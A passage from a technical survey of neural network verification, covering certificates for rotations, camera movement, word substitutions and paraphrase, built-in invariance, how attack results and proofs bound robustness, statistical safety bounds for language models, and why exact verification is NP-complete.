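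The researchers used an image generator that builds each picture from a random vector, with an adjustable list of concepts as an intermediate step. In one test, they added Gaussian noise to the random vector and certified an L2 radius around it. In the other, they flipped each concept with a fixed probability before the generator drew the picture and certified how many concepts could flip without changing the label. They compared a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier built on the same underlying network.

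The concept model had no consistent advantage. On bird images, with 15 concepts, the ordinary classifier generally had the larger certified radius under Gaussian noise, and its certificates for flipped concepts were as good or better. On an easier dataset with ten categories, both models were too stable for the test to distinguish them. Under deliberate attack, the concept model was more robust when the attacker changed the random vector but less robust when the attacker changed the concepts. All the images came from the generator, and the researchers kept only those on which the two models agreed, so the results may not apply to photographs.

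On the bird images, the distance that the model's concept vector moved predicted label flips better than the number of concepts that changed, which is a reason to certify the vector as well as the label. For yes-or-no concepts, ordinary smoothing could certify the vector by taking a separate vote on each concept. The error probabilities would add up to at most 1.5% for 15 concepts at 0.1% each. The certified radius is a harder problem, because the radius for the whole list would be the smallest of the 15, and a single borderline concept could reduce it almost to zero. Kumar and Goldstein describe a similar difficulty in image segmentation, where certifying every pixel separately often leaves some pixels undecided.

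## Rotations, rewordings and other transformations

The certificates described so far cover changes with a small norm, but even a slight rotation has a large one. Suppose a color image is 200 pixels wide and high, with a black left half and a white right half. Rotating it by one degree moves the ends of the boundary between the halves by about 1.7 pixels, which turns some pixels from black to white. The L-infinity norm of this change is the full brightness range, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. The L2 norm is about 20, while the best smoothed ImageNet classifier described above had a certified accuracy of only 40% at a radius of 2.

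The rotated images themselves are a much smaller set. Each depends on a single number, the angle, so together they trace a curve through the space of images. A certificate for rotation has to cover this curve and as little else as possible. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes this as much harder than certifying a norm ball, because each pixel's brightness varies in a highly nonlinear way as the image turns.

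### Bounding each pixel over a range of angles

To rotate an image, a program calculates where each pixel of the new image lay in the original. That position usually falls between four pixels, so the program blends their values, giving closer pixels more weight. This is called bilinear interpolation.

As the angle θ changes, the brightness p(θ) of a pixel follows a curve. A method called DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines:

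aθ + b ≤ p(θ) ≤ a′θ + b′.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepG finds the lower line by sampling some angles and picking the line that stays below all the sampled values and is closest to them on average. DeepG then lowers the line to allow for the angles it did not sample.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 when the image is rotated by 0°, 1° and 2°. The best line below these three points is 0.2 + 0.2θ, which touches the first and the last. The curve could dip below the line between the points. To bound this dip, DeepG calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change, say 0.2 per degree. It then splits the range into half-degree pieces and calculates the gap at the midpoint of each. Every angle is within 0.25° of a midpoint, so the gap there is at most 0.05 smaller than at the nearest midpoint.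 If the smallest gap at a midpoint is 0.02, the curve can dip at most 0.03 below the line, so 0.17 + 0.2θ is a valid lower bound for every angle from 0° to 2°.

A verifier such as CROWN can treat these lines as an extra first layer whose only input is the angle θ. The lines for all pixels use the same θ, so opposite effects of the rotation can cancel, as x2 did in the small network.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their version of DeepG, called Super-DeepG, finds equally precise lines using formulas that a graphics card can apply to all pixels at once. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, DeepG took about 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds with equivalent settings. Part of this speedup comes from the hardware, since DeepG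 ran on an ordinary processor.

Super-DeepG proved that a network classifies 98 of 100 handwritten digits correctly at every rotation of up to 30°. The network misclassified the other two even without rotation, so no sound verifier could have done better. On CIFAR-10, a network classified 74 of 100 images correctly without rotation, and Super-DeepG certified 65 of them for rotations of up to 10°. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, it certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network not trained to withstand rotation.

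These results depend on cutting the range of angles into pieces and verifying each piece separately, since a straight line fits a short stretch of curve better than a long one. With pieces of 6° instead of 1°, Super-DeepG certified only 86 of the 100 digits. The piecewise linear method from 2024 replaces each straight line with a bent one. It certified 91 digits with 6° pieces, but took 28 seconds per image, compared with about one second for Super-DeepG.

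Plain intervals do much worse on networks that weren't trained for them. A fast method called FGV bounds each pixel's brightness separately, ignoring that all the pixels rotate by the same angle. On the CIFAR-10 network, FGV certified no more than 23% of images, even when Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues split the 20° range into ten million pieces. On a network trained for interval bounds, both methods certified about 63%.

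The approach also works for scaling, shearing and shifting an image. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) extends DeepG to three-dimensional objects made of separate points, and adds tapering and twisting. Super-DeepG so far covers only classification, but runway detection also requires a bound on where the network places the runway in the image.

### Smoothing over the transformation

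Randomized smoothing can take a majority vote over transformed copies of an image instead of noisy ones. To certify robustness to changes in brightness, for example, the system adds a random amount of brightness to each copy. Adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, so brightening the input only shifts the distribution of the copies, just as perturbing an input shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. The formula for the certified radius therefore still holds, with σ and R measured in units of brightness.

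*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified 70.0% of ImageNet photographs in this way for brightness changes of up to 40% of the full range. The certificate assumes that a pixel can become brighter than white. A real image file cuts such values off at white, and darkening the image again doesn't restore the lost detail, so successive brightness changes no longer add up exactly.

Rotations don't add up exactly either. Rotating an image by 15° twice interpolates it twice, and the result differs slightly from a single rotation by 30°. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, deal with this by bounding the difference. If T_γ(x) is the image x after a rotation by γ with interpolation, they look for a number E such that

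‖T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x)‖ ≤ E

for every rotation γ that an attacker may use and nearly every random angle β that the smoothed model may add. They then make the classifier stable against any pixel change with an L2 length of up to E, so that it gives both versions of the image the same label. For the classifier, the rotations then add up.

This requires two layers of voting. The outer vote uses randomly rotated copies of the image, and an inner vote for each copy uses versions with added pixel noise. If the outer vote uses σ = 30° and splits 90% to 10%, the certified range is about 38° in each direction, minus a small allowance for random angles at which the bound E fails. In one ImageNet test, each certificate used 50 rotated copies with 2,500 noisy versions of each, or 125,000 runs of the network, and took about 100 seconds.

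If an image has been changed by less than R before a system receives it, a norm ball of radius R around the received image contains the original, so a certificate for that ball also covers the original. The same reasoning fails for rotation, because interpolation alters the image and rotating it back doesn't recover the original. DeepG therefore shows that rotating a known original won't change its label, but not that a received image has the same label as its unknown original.

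To close this gap, Fischer and colleagues calculate the range of values each pixel could have had in any original that leads to the received image. They then bound the interpolation error over all these possible originals. A version that needs less computation uses an error bound estimated from other images, which they expect to hold for at least 99% of new digits. With this version, they certified that the label was correct and the same as the original's for 91 of 100 digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°.

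Li, Rimanic and colleagues rotate the image to many angles across the range to be certified, instead of using random rotations. They then use ordinary pixel noise to certify an L2 radius around each rotated image. If every possible rotation in the range is less than the smallest certified radius from one of these images, the label cannot change anywhere in the range.

The balls have to be close together. A small rotation moves the black-and-white image from the start of this section by an L2 distance of about 25 per degree. Balls with a radius of 0.5 would have to be about 0.04° apart, so covering 30° in each direction would take about 1,500 of them. To check that there are no gaps, the researchers compare the image at many more angles and use a Lipschitz bound for the angles in between, much as DeepG does. This check takes little compute because it doesn't involve the network, but certifying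 one ImageNet photograph still took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

The table shows the share of test images that each method certified with the correct label. The networks differ from column to column, and the Super-DeepG tests used only 100 images each.

| Images | Rotation | Super-DeepG | Fischer and colleagues | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ±30° | 98% | 90% | – |
| Handwritten digits | ±50° | – | 82% | 97.4% |
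| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 65% | 37% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | – | 22% | 63.6% |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 18% | – | – |
| ImageNet | ±30° | – | 16% (random angles only) | 30.4% |

The 16% is a weaker result than the others. Finding the largest interpolation error over all angles was too slow for ImageNet, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten random angles. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst angle. Unlike Super-DeepG's deterministic bounds, each certificate from either smoothing method also has a small chance of being wrong.

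The smoothed ImageNet model behind the 30.4% figure was much less accurate on upright photographs than an ordinary model, classifying 46.2% correctly compared with 74.4%. When Li, Rimanic and colleagues searched for the worst rotation within 30°, the smoothed model was right on 37.8% of photographs and the ordinary one on 37.0%, so smoothing hardly improved accuracy under attack by rotation alone. The smoothed model's advantage is that its result for 30.4% of the photographs doesn't depend on how well someone searched, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

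### Camera movement and generated images

Moving a camera changes an image in more complicated ways than rotating a picture does, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones and can block them from view. The MetaRoom benchmark, part of the 2026 verification competition, uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate the image a camera would take from each position. For a small range of movement, the benchmark gives the lowest and highest brightness of every pixel, and the verifier has to prove that the label stays the same for every image within these limits.

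According to Ladner and colleagues, the best verifiers proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples for six. But the ranges are tiny, around 0.01 millimeters of forward or backward movement or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, which shifts an object ten meters away by about 0.04 millimeters. Covering one centimeter of movement would take 500 such ranges. Separate limits for each pixel also allow many images that no camera movement could produce, which makes the proofs harder than necessary.

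Other changes, such as different weather or a different style of handwriting, have no formula, but a generative model can be used instead. The verifier joins the generator to the classifier and treats them as one network, whose inputs are the few numbers that control the generated change. Setting a range for each of those numbers then defines a complicated set of images.

One benchmark in the competition does this for slanted handwriting. The generator receives a digit and a short code for the amount and kind of slant, and the classifier has to label every resulting image correctly. Several verifiers settled all 72 properties, proving 64 and refuting eight. In another benchmark, a generator draws the view from a car with an obstacle at a specified distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the specified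 distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best verifiers proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted twelve.

These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet road at night, proofs about the joined network don't apply to that scene. It may also produce images that no camera would take, and a counterexample among those might be harmless. Slanting has an exact formula, so someone could compare the generator's images with correctly slanted ones. For weather, the only comparison is with photographs, and a finite collection can't establish that the generator covers everything.

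### Word substitutions and deletions

For text, the simplest set to certify is defined by a list of allowed replacements for each word. Suppose a classifier gives each word a score and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In "a delightful but slow film", "delightful" scores 2.0, "slow" −0.8 and "film" 0.3, and the other words score zero. The replacements for "delightful" are "enjoyable" at 1.2 and "pleasant" at 0.9, and those for "slow" are "unhurried" at −0.2 and "sluggish" at −1.1. Choosing the lowest-scoring word at each position gives the lowest possible total, 0.9 − 1.1 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the classifier calls all nine versions of the review positive.

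The reduction in work grows quickly with sentence length. A 20-word sentence with five possible replacements per word has almost four quadrillion versions, but the calculation needs only 120 word scores. In a neural network, each word is a vector instead of a single score. The verifier can draw a box around the vectors of the words allowed at each position and use bound propagation to carry these boxes through the layers. The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word, so the bounds are looser than in the example.

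Ladner and colleagues cite certificates for word substitutions from 2019 and work on deletions from 2020. A deletion fits the same scheme if a word can contribute either its usual score or nothing. In the example, deleting "delightful" lowers the total from 1.5 to −0.5, and the review becomes negative, which is right because the remaining words contain no praise. For deletions, it often makes more sense to require that the model does not become more confident as words disappear. In networks that read words in order, a deletion also shifts the position of every later word, and the bounds have to allow for that.

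Majority voting can certify a prediction against word substitutions without a list of allowed replacements. Suppose a model classifies many copies of a 20-word sentence, each showing four randomly chosen words and hiding the rest. Replacing one word affects only the 20% of copies that show it, and replacing two affects about 37%. If 90% of the copies receive the original label, at least 70% still receive it after one replacement and at least 53% after two, so the majority label stays the same.

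This certificate covers every replacement, including "terrible" for "delightful", so it guarantees that the label stays the same even when it should change. A word list avoids this problem only if whoever writes it has checked that each replacement fits the sentence, since "cool" can replace "great" in a film review but not in a heater review.

### Drawing a box around rewordings

A list of replacements can't cover every way to reword a whole sentence, so the competition's safeNLP benchmark uses sentence embeddings. It has two collections of sentences, one about whether a chatbot is human and one of medical questions. A classifier for such sentences might help ensure that a chatbot discloses that it is not human, or stop it from giving dangerous medical advice.

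For each sentence that the classifier should detect, the designers generate variants by altering characters, altering words and having a language model reword the whole sentence. The encoder Sentence-BERT turns each variant into a vector, with 30 coordinates in the benchmark. The designers take the lowest and highest value of each coordinate to get the smallest box that contains all the variants. The verifier then has to prove that a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 units, gives the correct label for every point in the box.

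The best verifiers settled all 1,080 properties within the limit of 20 seconds each, proving 418 and refuting 662. But each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. So a refutation doesn't show that a rewording of the sentence would fool the classifier.

The 418 proofs are also limited because they start from the embedding. Nobody has proved that the encoder, a much larger network than the classifier, places every rewording of a sentence inside the box. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, measured in *NLP Verification* how often new rewordings land in boxes that a verifier has approved. Their best boxes contained up to 47.67% of newly generated sentences. They consider this encouraging because the boxes fill only a tiny part of the embedding space, but more than half of the new sentences still have no guarantee.

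New rewordings often fall outside the box because they have to be within its range on all 30 coordinates. If the box comes from 20 rewordings, a 21st is equally likely to have any rank on a given coordinate, so the chance that it is neither the lowest nor the highest is 19/21, or about 90%. If the coordinates were independent, the chance of being within range on all 30 would be only about 5%. With 100 rewordings, it would rise to 55%. Real coordinates are related, so the true figures will differ. Adding rewordings also makes the box larger, which makes the property harder to prove.

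A larger box is also more likely to contain the embeddings of sentences with a different meaning. Its corners combine the extreme values of different rewordings, and the embedding of an unrelated question could fall there, in which case the proof would guarantee that the question gets the wrong label.

The proof is useful only for predicting how the classifier will label sentences that nobody has tried yet, and that requires knowing in advance which sentences have embeddings inside the verified box. Checking this at run time doesn't help, because a system that has a new sentence's embedding can run the classifier on it.

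A proof about all rewordings would need a formal rule for deciding whether any two sentences mean the same thing, and no such rule exists. A developer could let another language model decide, but the certificate would then cover whatever that model accepts, including its mistakes. Defining "same meaning" as a small distance between embeddings assumes that the encoder represents meaning correctly, which is part of what the proof was supposed to establish. Even people disagree about whether "Can I take this with alcohol?" and "Is it dangerous to take this with alcohol?" are the same question, and the correct yes-or-no answers are opposites.

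### Building the invariance in

When a transformation has an exact definition, designers can sometimes build a network whose output doesn't change under it, so that no verifier has to check individual inputs. This works when the transformations form a group, meaning that doing one after another gives a transformation also in the group, and each has an inverse that undoes it. The rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group, as do all the ways of reordering a list. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, call the set of all transformed versions of an input its orbit. An invariant network gives the same output for every input in an orbit.

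Any network φ becomes invariant if its outputs are averaged over the group G:

φ̄(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ φ(gx), with the sum running over all g in G.

To prove this, take any transformation h in G and apply it to the input first:

φ̄(hx) = (1/|G|) · Σ φ(ghx).

As g runs through the group, gh equals each member k exactly once, when g = kh⁻¹. The second sum therefore has the same terms as the first in a different order, so φ̄(hx) = φ̄(x). The proof holds for every input and for a network of any size, and it applies to the representation as well as the decision.

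In the small network, the group might consist of two transformations, flipping the sign of x2 and leaving x2 unchanged. For the reference input and its flipped version, the representations (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) average to (0.5, 0.5), and the score is still 0.3. But h1 − h2 is now zero for every input, so the probe can never trigger an alarm, which requires a difference above 0.5. A designer therefore has to be sure that no later use of the representation will depend on information that averaging removes.

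The proof requires averaging over the whole group. If a system averages over a random sample of rotations, the rotated input produces a different set of images than the original, and the two averages agree only approximately. A limited range such as ±30° is not a group either, because two 30° rotations make 60°, which is outside the range. Extending the range to a full circle makes it a group, but a network that gives the same output for every rotation can't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

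Rotating a digital image by 45° pushes its corners out of the frame, and rotating back can't restore them, so the transformation has no inverse. Li, Rimanic and colleagues avoid part of this problem by blackening everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which discards about 21% of a square picture. Interpolation remains a problem inside the circle. Rotating a square image by a multiple of 90° avoids both problems, because it only moves whole pixels to new positions.

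Averaging also requires one run of the network for each member of the group, while equivariant layers need only one run. As in the small network, whose score ignores the sign of x2, each layer's output changes in a known way when its input is transformed, and a symmetric operation such as a sum removes that change at the end. Convolutional layers do this for shifts, because they apply the same weights at every position. Here too the proof fails at the border, where a shifted object can leave the picture.

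A third option is to convert every input to a standard form before it enters the network. Schuchardt and Günnemann call a function that does this a canonical map. It sends all members of an orbit to the same representative, so any network that receives only the representative is invariant. For the small network, replacing x2 with its absolute value is enough. For a multiple-choice question, a program can sort the options alphabetically. This takes almost no computation, but a small change of another kind can now have a large effect. Correcting a typo in the first letter of an option could move it from the top of the list to the bottom, and the model might then give a different answer.

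Language models often depend on the order of the options, and all the methods above can remove this dependence. With four options, averaging requires 24 runs, one for each order, and the program has to credit each score to the option's text, not its letter. Ten options would require more than 3.6 million runs. With four options, averaging over only the orders produced by repeatedly moving the last option to the front takes four runs. These orders also form a group, but the guarantee then covers only changes of that kind.

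Changing how the model processes the options can make its answer independent of their order in a single run. Each token in a transformer collects information from other tokens through attention, a weighted sum that doesn't itself depend on their order. Order matters only because the model also receives each token's position and each token can attend only to what comes before it. A designer can therefore give every option the same starting position and prevent the options from attending to each other. The vectors for an option then depend only on its own text and the question. The tokens after the options start at a fixed position and combine information from all the options through a sum, so every order gives the same answer, at least in exact arithmetic. The options can't carry labels that depend on their order, such as "A" and "B". Most models were not trained on text in this form, so they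 may be less accurate.

Built-in invariance can also extend a certificate for small changes. If a network's label is guaranteed to stay the same within a ball, and the network is invariant to a group of transformations, then the label also stays the same for every transformed version of every input in the ball. Schuchardt and Günnemann apply this to sets of points, such as the atoms of a molecule or the output of a laser scanner. They prove that smoothing with equal noise in all directions preserves invariance to rotations, reflections, shifts and reordering of the points. Suppose two points on a line are at 0 and 1, and the certified radius is 0.1. Moving them to 5 and 6.1 is a change with an L2 length of about 7.1. If the network is invariant to shifts, we can subtract the average movement of 5.05. The remaining change has a length of about 0.07, so the certificate covers it.

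None of these constructions works for paraphrase. Averaging would require a complete list of the sentences that share a meaning, and a canonical map would have to turn all of them into exactly the same text. A developer could ask a language model to rewrite every request in a standard form, which might well make the system more stable. But this would be a canonical map only if every rewording led to the same standard form, and proving that would again require proving that a model is stable under paraphrase.

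## How test results and proofs bound the same quantity

Developers can only test stability under paraphrase, but they can both test and prove stability under small changes to pixels, so the pixel case shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. A test disproves a claim of stability if it finds a failure, but finding none does not prove the claim. A certificate does prove it, though the claim may still be true when an attempt at a proof fails.

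In the small network at radius 0.16, about 3.1% of the allowed inputs belong to class B. A tester who draws 50 inputs at random has a 0.969⁵⁰ ≈ 21% chance of finding no failures, although a gradient search finds one in a single step. Proof methods can instead understate stability. At radius 0.1, for example, the decision is stable, but interval bounds can't prove it.

In their survey *SoK*, Li and colleagues note that when a verifier cannot certify an input, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose. Looseness can be by far the more common reason. In Wang and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, branch and bound proved stability for most of the images that linear bounds alone had failed to certify.

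A counterexample is easier to check than a proof because anyone can run the network on it. Ladner and colleagues settle disagreements in the verification competition by checking counterexamples. If one verifier reports a proof and another reports a violation, the violation counts only if it comes with a valid counterexample. If no verifier finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests whether verifiers report false proofs. It uses 26 networks trained to misclassify 206 chosen inputs but handle most others correctly, so that ordinary attacks would miss the failures. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these inputs must be unsound. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a counterexample, including the winner, which had one.

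### A range for the true value

For a single input, a test gives an upper bound on the lowest score, and a proof gives a lower bound. At radius 0.1, the test point (0.4, 0.2) scores 0.1, so the lowest score is at most 0.1. Interval bounds prove that it is at least −0.1. Linear bounds raise that lower bound to 0.1, so the lowest score is exactly 0.1.

A better search lowers the upper limit. *E-Globe* (2026) compares two search methods on 100 small photographs. A standard gradient attack took 0.002 seconds on average, but its result was often more than 0.2 above the true minimum. The paper's own method came within 0.005 every time.

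The same reasoning applies to a whole test set:

certified share ≤ truly robust share ≤ share that survives attack.

Every certified input is robust, and every robust input survives every attack, so the share of inputs that are robust lies between the share certified and the share that survives the attacks tried. These two bounds can be far apart. For CLIP's features in Xia and colleagues' experiment, they were 37.2% and 100% at radius 0.5.

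*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this ordering to check its certificates. The researchers ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and confirmed that more images survived than they had certified. The opposite result would have exposed a false certificate. But a few false certificates would not reverse the order if the gap is wide, so it is safer to compare image by image, because even one certified image that fails under attack reveals an error.

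The competition report also gives results for six image classifiers that researchers trained to be easy to certify. The verifier α,β-CROWN checked each classifier on 10,000 test images, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier is complete, so if it finished without a proof, the network misclassifies either the image itself or an allowed variation of it. Robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change, therefore lies between the certified share and the certified share plus the share on which the verifier ran out of time.

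| Images and L-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
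| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so the proofs don't settle which network in each pair is more robust. In the first pair, the standard network's certified share is almost six percentage points higher than the wide one's, but the wide network could be anywhere from 12.3 points less robust to 8.6 points more robust. The wide network has more neurons for the verifier to split, so its lower certified share may only mean that it is harder to verify.

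Researchers also use both limits in training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that an attack gives a lower limit on the worst-case loss and interval bounds give an upper one. Training against attacks reduces the lower limit, but the resulting networks are hard to certify. Training on interval bounds reduces the upper limit and usually lowers accuracy.

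The method minimizes a weighted sum of the interval loss and a term that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on attacked images and an adversarially trained "teacher" network's outputs on the originals. Copying the teacher's outputs led to certified accuracy up to 5.40 points higher than copying its internal features. The weighted sum is not a bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier still has to certify the finished network.

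### Comparisons that go wrong

The range between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is valid only if both figures describe the same model, inputs and perturbation set. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified accuracy for L2 changes against accuracy under L-infinity attacks. It attributes the gap partly to certificates being conservative and partly to the mismatch in norms. Because the norms differ, neither figure bounds the other, and the plot can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

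Test results and certificates that use different norms can be compared by converting one norm to the other. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that classify network traffic. In one dataset, an attacker can change 25 features by up to 0.05 each. An L2 certificate with a radius of 0.05 covers changing all 25 features by only 0.05/√25 = 0.01 each, and covering the full attack requires a radius of 0.05 × √25 = 0.25. For LLaMA3-8B, certified accuracy was 82% at a radius of 0.05 and 65% at 0.25, so only the 65% is a lower bound on accuracy under this attack.

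The two figures must also measure the same kind of success. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, ordinary smoothing certified a stable label for 70.06% of images, but a stable and correct label for only 56.08%. Comparing the 70.06% with accuracy under attack would make the certificates look too good.

Using different denominators can hide an impossible result. Suppose a model classifies 80% of images correctly, and 75% of those are still classified correctly under attack. That is 60% of all images, so a certified accuracy of 62% of all images must be wrong, even though 62% is lower than 75%.

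With randomized smoothing, the attack must also target the smoothed model rather than the original network. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, then on average ten out of 10,000 could be false.

### What random trials can guarantee

Random tests can't prove that failures never happen, but they can limit how often they happen. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

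p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n random trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, the bound is 1%. Establishing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

If 50 random inputs to the small network all pass, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 5.8% at 95% confidence. The network fails on 3.1% of the square, so the limit is correct, but the claim that its decision is stable is false.

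When some trials fail, researchers commonly use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives lower and upper limits on the failure rate. For example, six failures in 300 trials give a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the trials came from. If users of the small network mostly entered values of x1 between 0.34 and 0.35, nearly every input would fail, and an attacker could choose such an input every time. Certified accuracy has the same limit. The 66.04% in the table is the result for 10,000 particular images, and as an estimate for new images from the same source, it has a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

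Choosing a model after seeing its test results also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally poor monitors on separate samples, and each has a 5% chance of passing every trial by luck. The chance that at least one passes them all is 64%, and the developer will probably pick that one.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) addresses this problem for judges, which are models that assess whether another model's responses are safe. Its bound on a judge's error holds for all the candidate judges at once, so a developer can choose among them after seeing the results. The bound applies after deployment only if the prompt distribution, the system prompt, and the judged model's weights and decoding procedure stay the same. The prompts may include attacks, but the developer must recompute the bound if deployment changes the prompt distribution.

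### Certifying language models over many prompts

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so researchers first have to determine how likely a harmful response is for each prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows why sampling is a poor way to find rare harms. If no sampled response is harmful, the lower bound on the probability of harm is zero, however many samples there are.

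One method searches for harmful responses by steering the model along a direction in its activations. It then adds up the probabilities that the original, unsteered model assigns to the responses it finds. If it finds two with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001, the total probability of a harmful response is at least 0.0003. With a poorly chosen direction, the method may find fewer harmful responses, but this lower bound is still valid. The method can show that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

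*BEAVER* computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a model's response is acceptable. It explores the most likely partial responses first and uses an automatic check to sort complete responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If the acceptable responses sorted so far have a total probability of 60% and the unacceptable ones 15%, the remaining 25% is undecided, so the chance of an acceptable response is between 60% and 85%. *BEAVER* classes a prompt as risky if this chance is certain to be below 90%, safe if it is certain to be at least 90%, and open otherwise.

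On 300 prompts meant to elicit toxic text, Qwen3-4B was risky on 54, safe on 142 and undecided on 104. Its true share of risky prompts in this sample is therefore between 18% and 53%. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the range is 31% to 75%, so the test doesn't show which of the two is safer. Llama-3.3-70B was riskier than both, with at least 93% of prompts risky.

The researchers conclude with 95% confidence that at least 14% of prompts in the whole distribution are risky for Qwen3-4B and at least 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This distribution is narrow, with at most 10,000 prompts made by combining each of 50 requests with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts. The results also depend on a toxicity classifier and cover only the first 32 tokens of each response.

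Which prompts a statistical guarantee covers is often unclear. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining them. A developer describes the possible scenarios as a graph, and the program draws random prompts from it. To test conversations with several turns, for example, the program follows random paths through a network of related harmful questions. In a test of driving advice, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe responses at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain.

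A guarantee for one prompt may not hold if the prompt is reworded. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, computed exact probabilities for a model's most likely continuations of a prompt and found that replacing a word with a synonym could change the results significantly. Their method also leaves out less likely tokens, so if it keeps 90% of the probability at each step, it covers only 35% of the total probability after ten tokens.

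### Choosing the evidence

Attacks are the best way to find faults before release, and one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that a model is always stable. They also take less computation than proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, runs a gradient attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting. In the main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Several verifiers therefore attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack fails.

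A proof is worth the effort when an attacker can choose the input, or when even a rare failure is unacceptable. It requires a precise perturbation set and a network the verifier can analyze. Statistical guarantees suit ordinary use, where inputs come from a stable source and occasional failures are tolerable. They can also show that a model is too unreliable to deploy, as they did for Qwen-VL's driving advice.

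When people deliberately reword their requests to a large language model, developers have to rely on the strongest attacks they can run, because neither a proof nor a random sample is enough. The share of prompts on which these attacks fail is only an upper limit on the share that is robust, and a better attack can lower that limit.

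## How large a model the proofs can reach

No verifier can yet analyze an entire large language model, which is partly why developers rely on attacks to test these models. Randomized smoothing works for a network of any size, but it certifies the smoothed model instead of the original. A proof about the original has to trace its internal calculations, and the computation required can grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

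### Why exact verification is hard

A complete verifier must always determine whether a counterexample exists. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete, according to the lecture slides in Lattice Land's *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, which cite *Reluplex*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution, such as a counterexample, can be checked quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

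The usual way to prove such a result is to show that networks can encode a problem already known to be hard. One such problem is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

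The idea is to use one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and one neuron per clause. For "a or b or not c", the neuron computes

ReLU(c − a − b).

This neuron outputs 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which violates the clause, and 0 for the other seven combinations. The sum of these neurons is the number of violated clauses, so the formula has a solution if some input of zeros and ones makes the sum zero.

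A verifier must also cover fractional inputs between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause neuron zero, even if the formula has no solution. The network therefore needs a second output, which adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both outputs zero is a solution to the formula, and a proof that no such input exists shows that the formula has no solution. A fast complete verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

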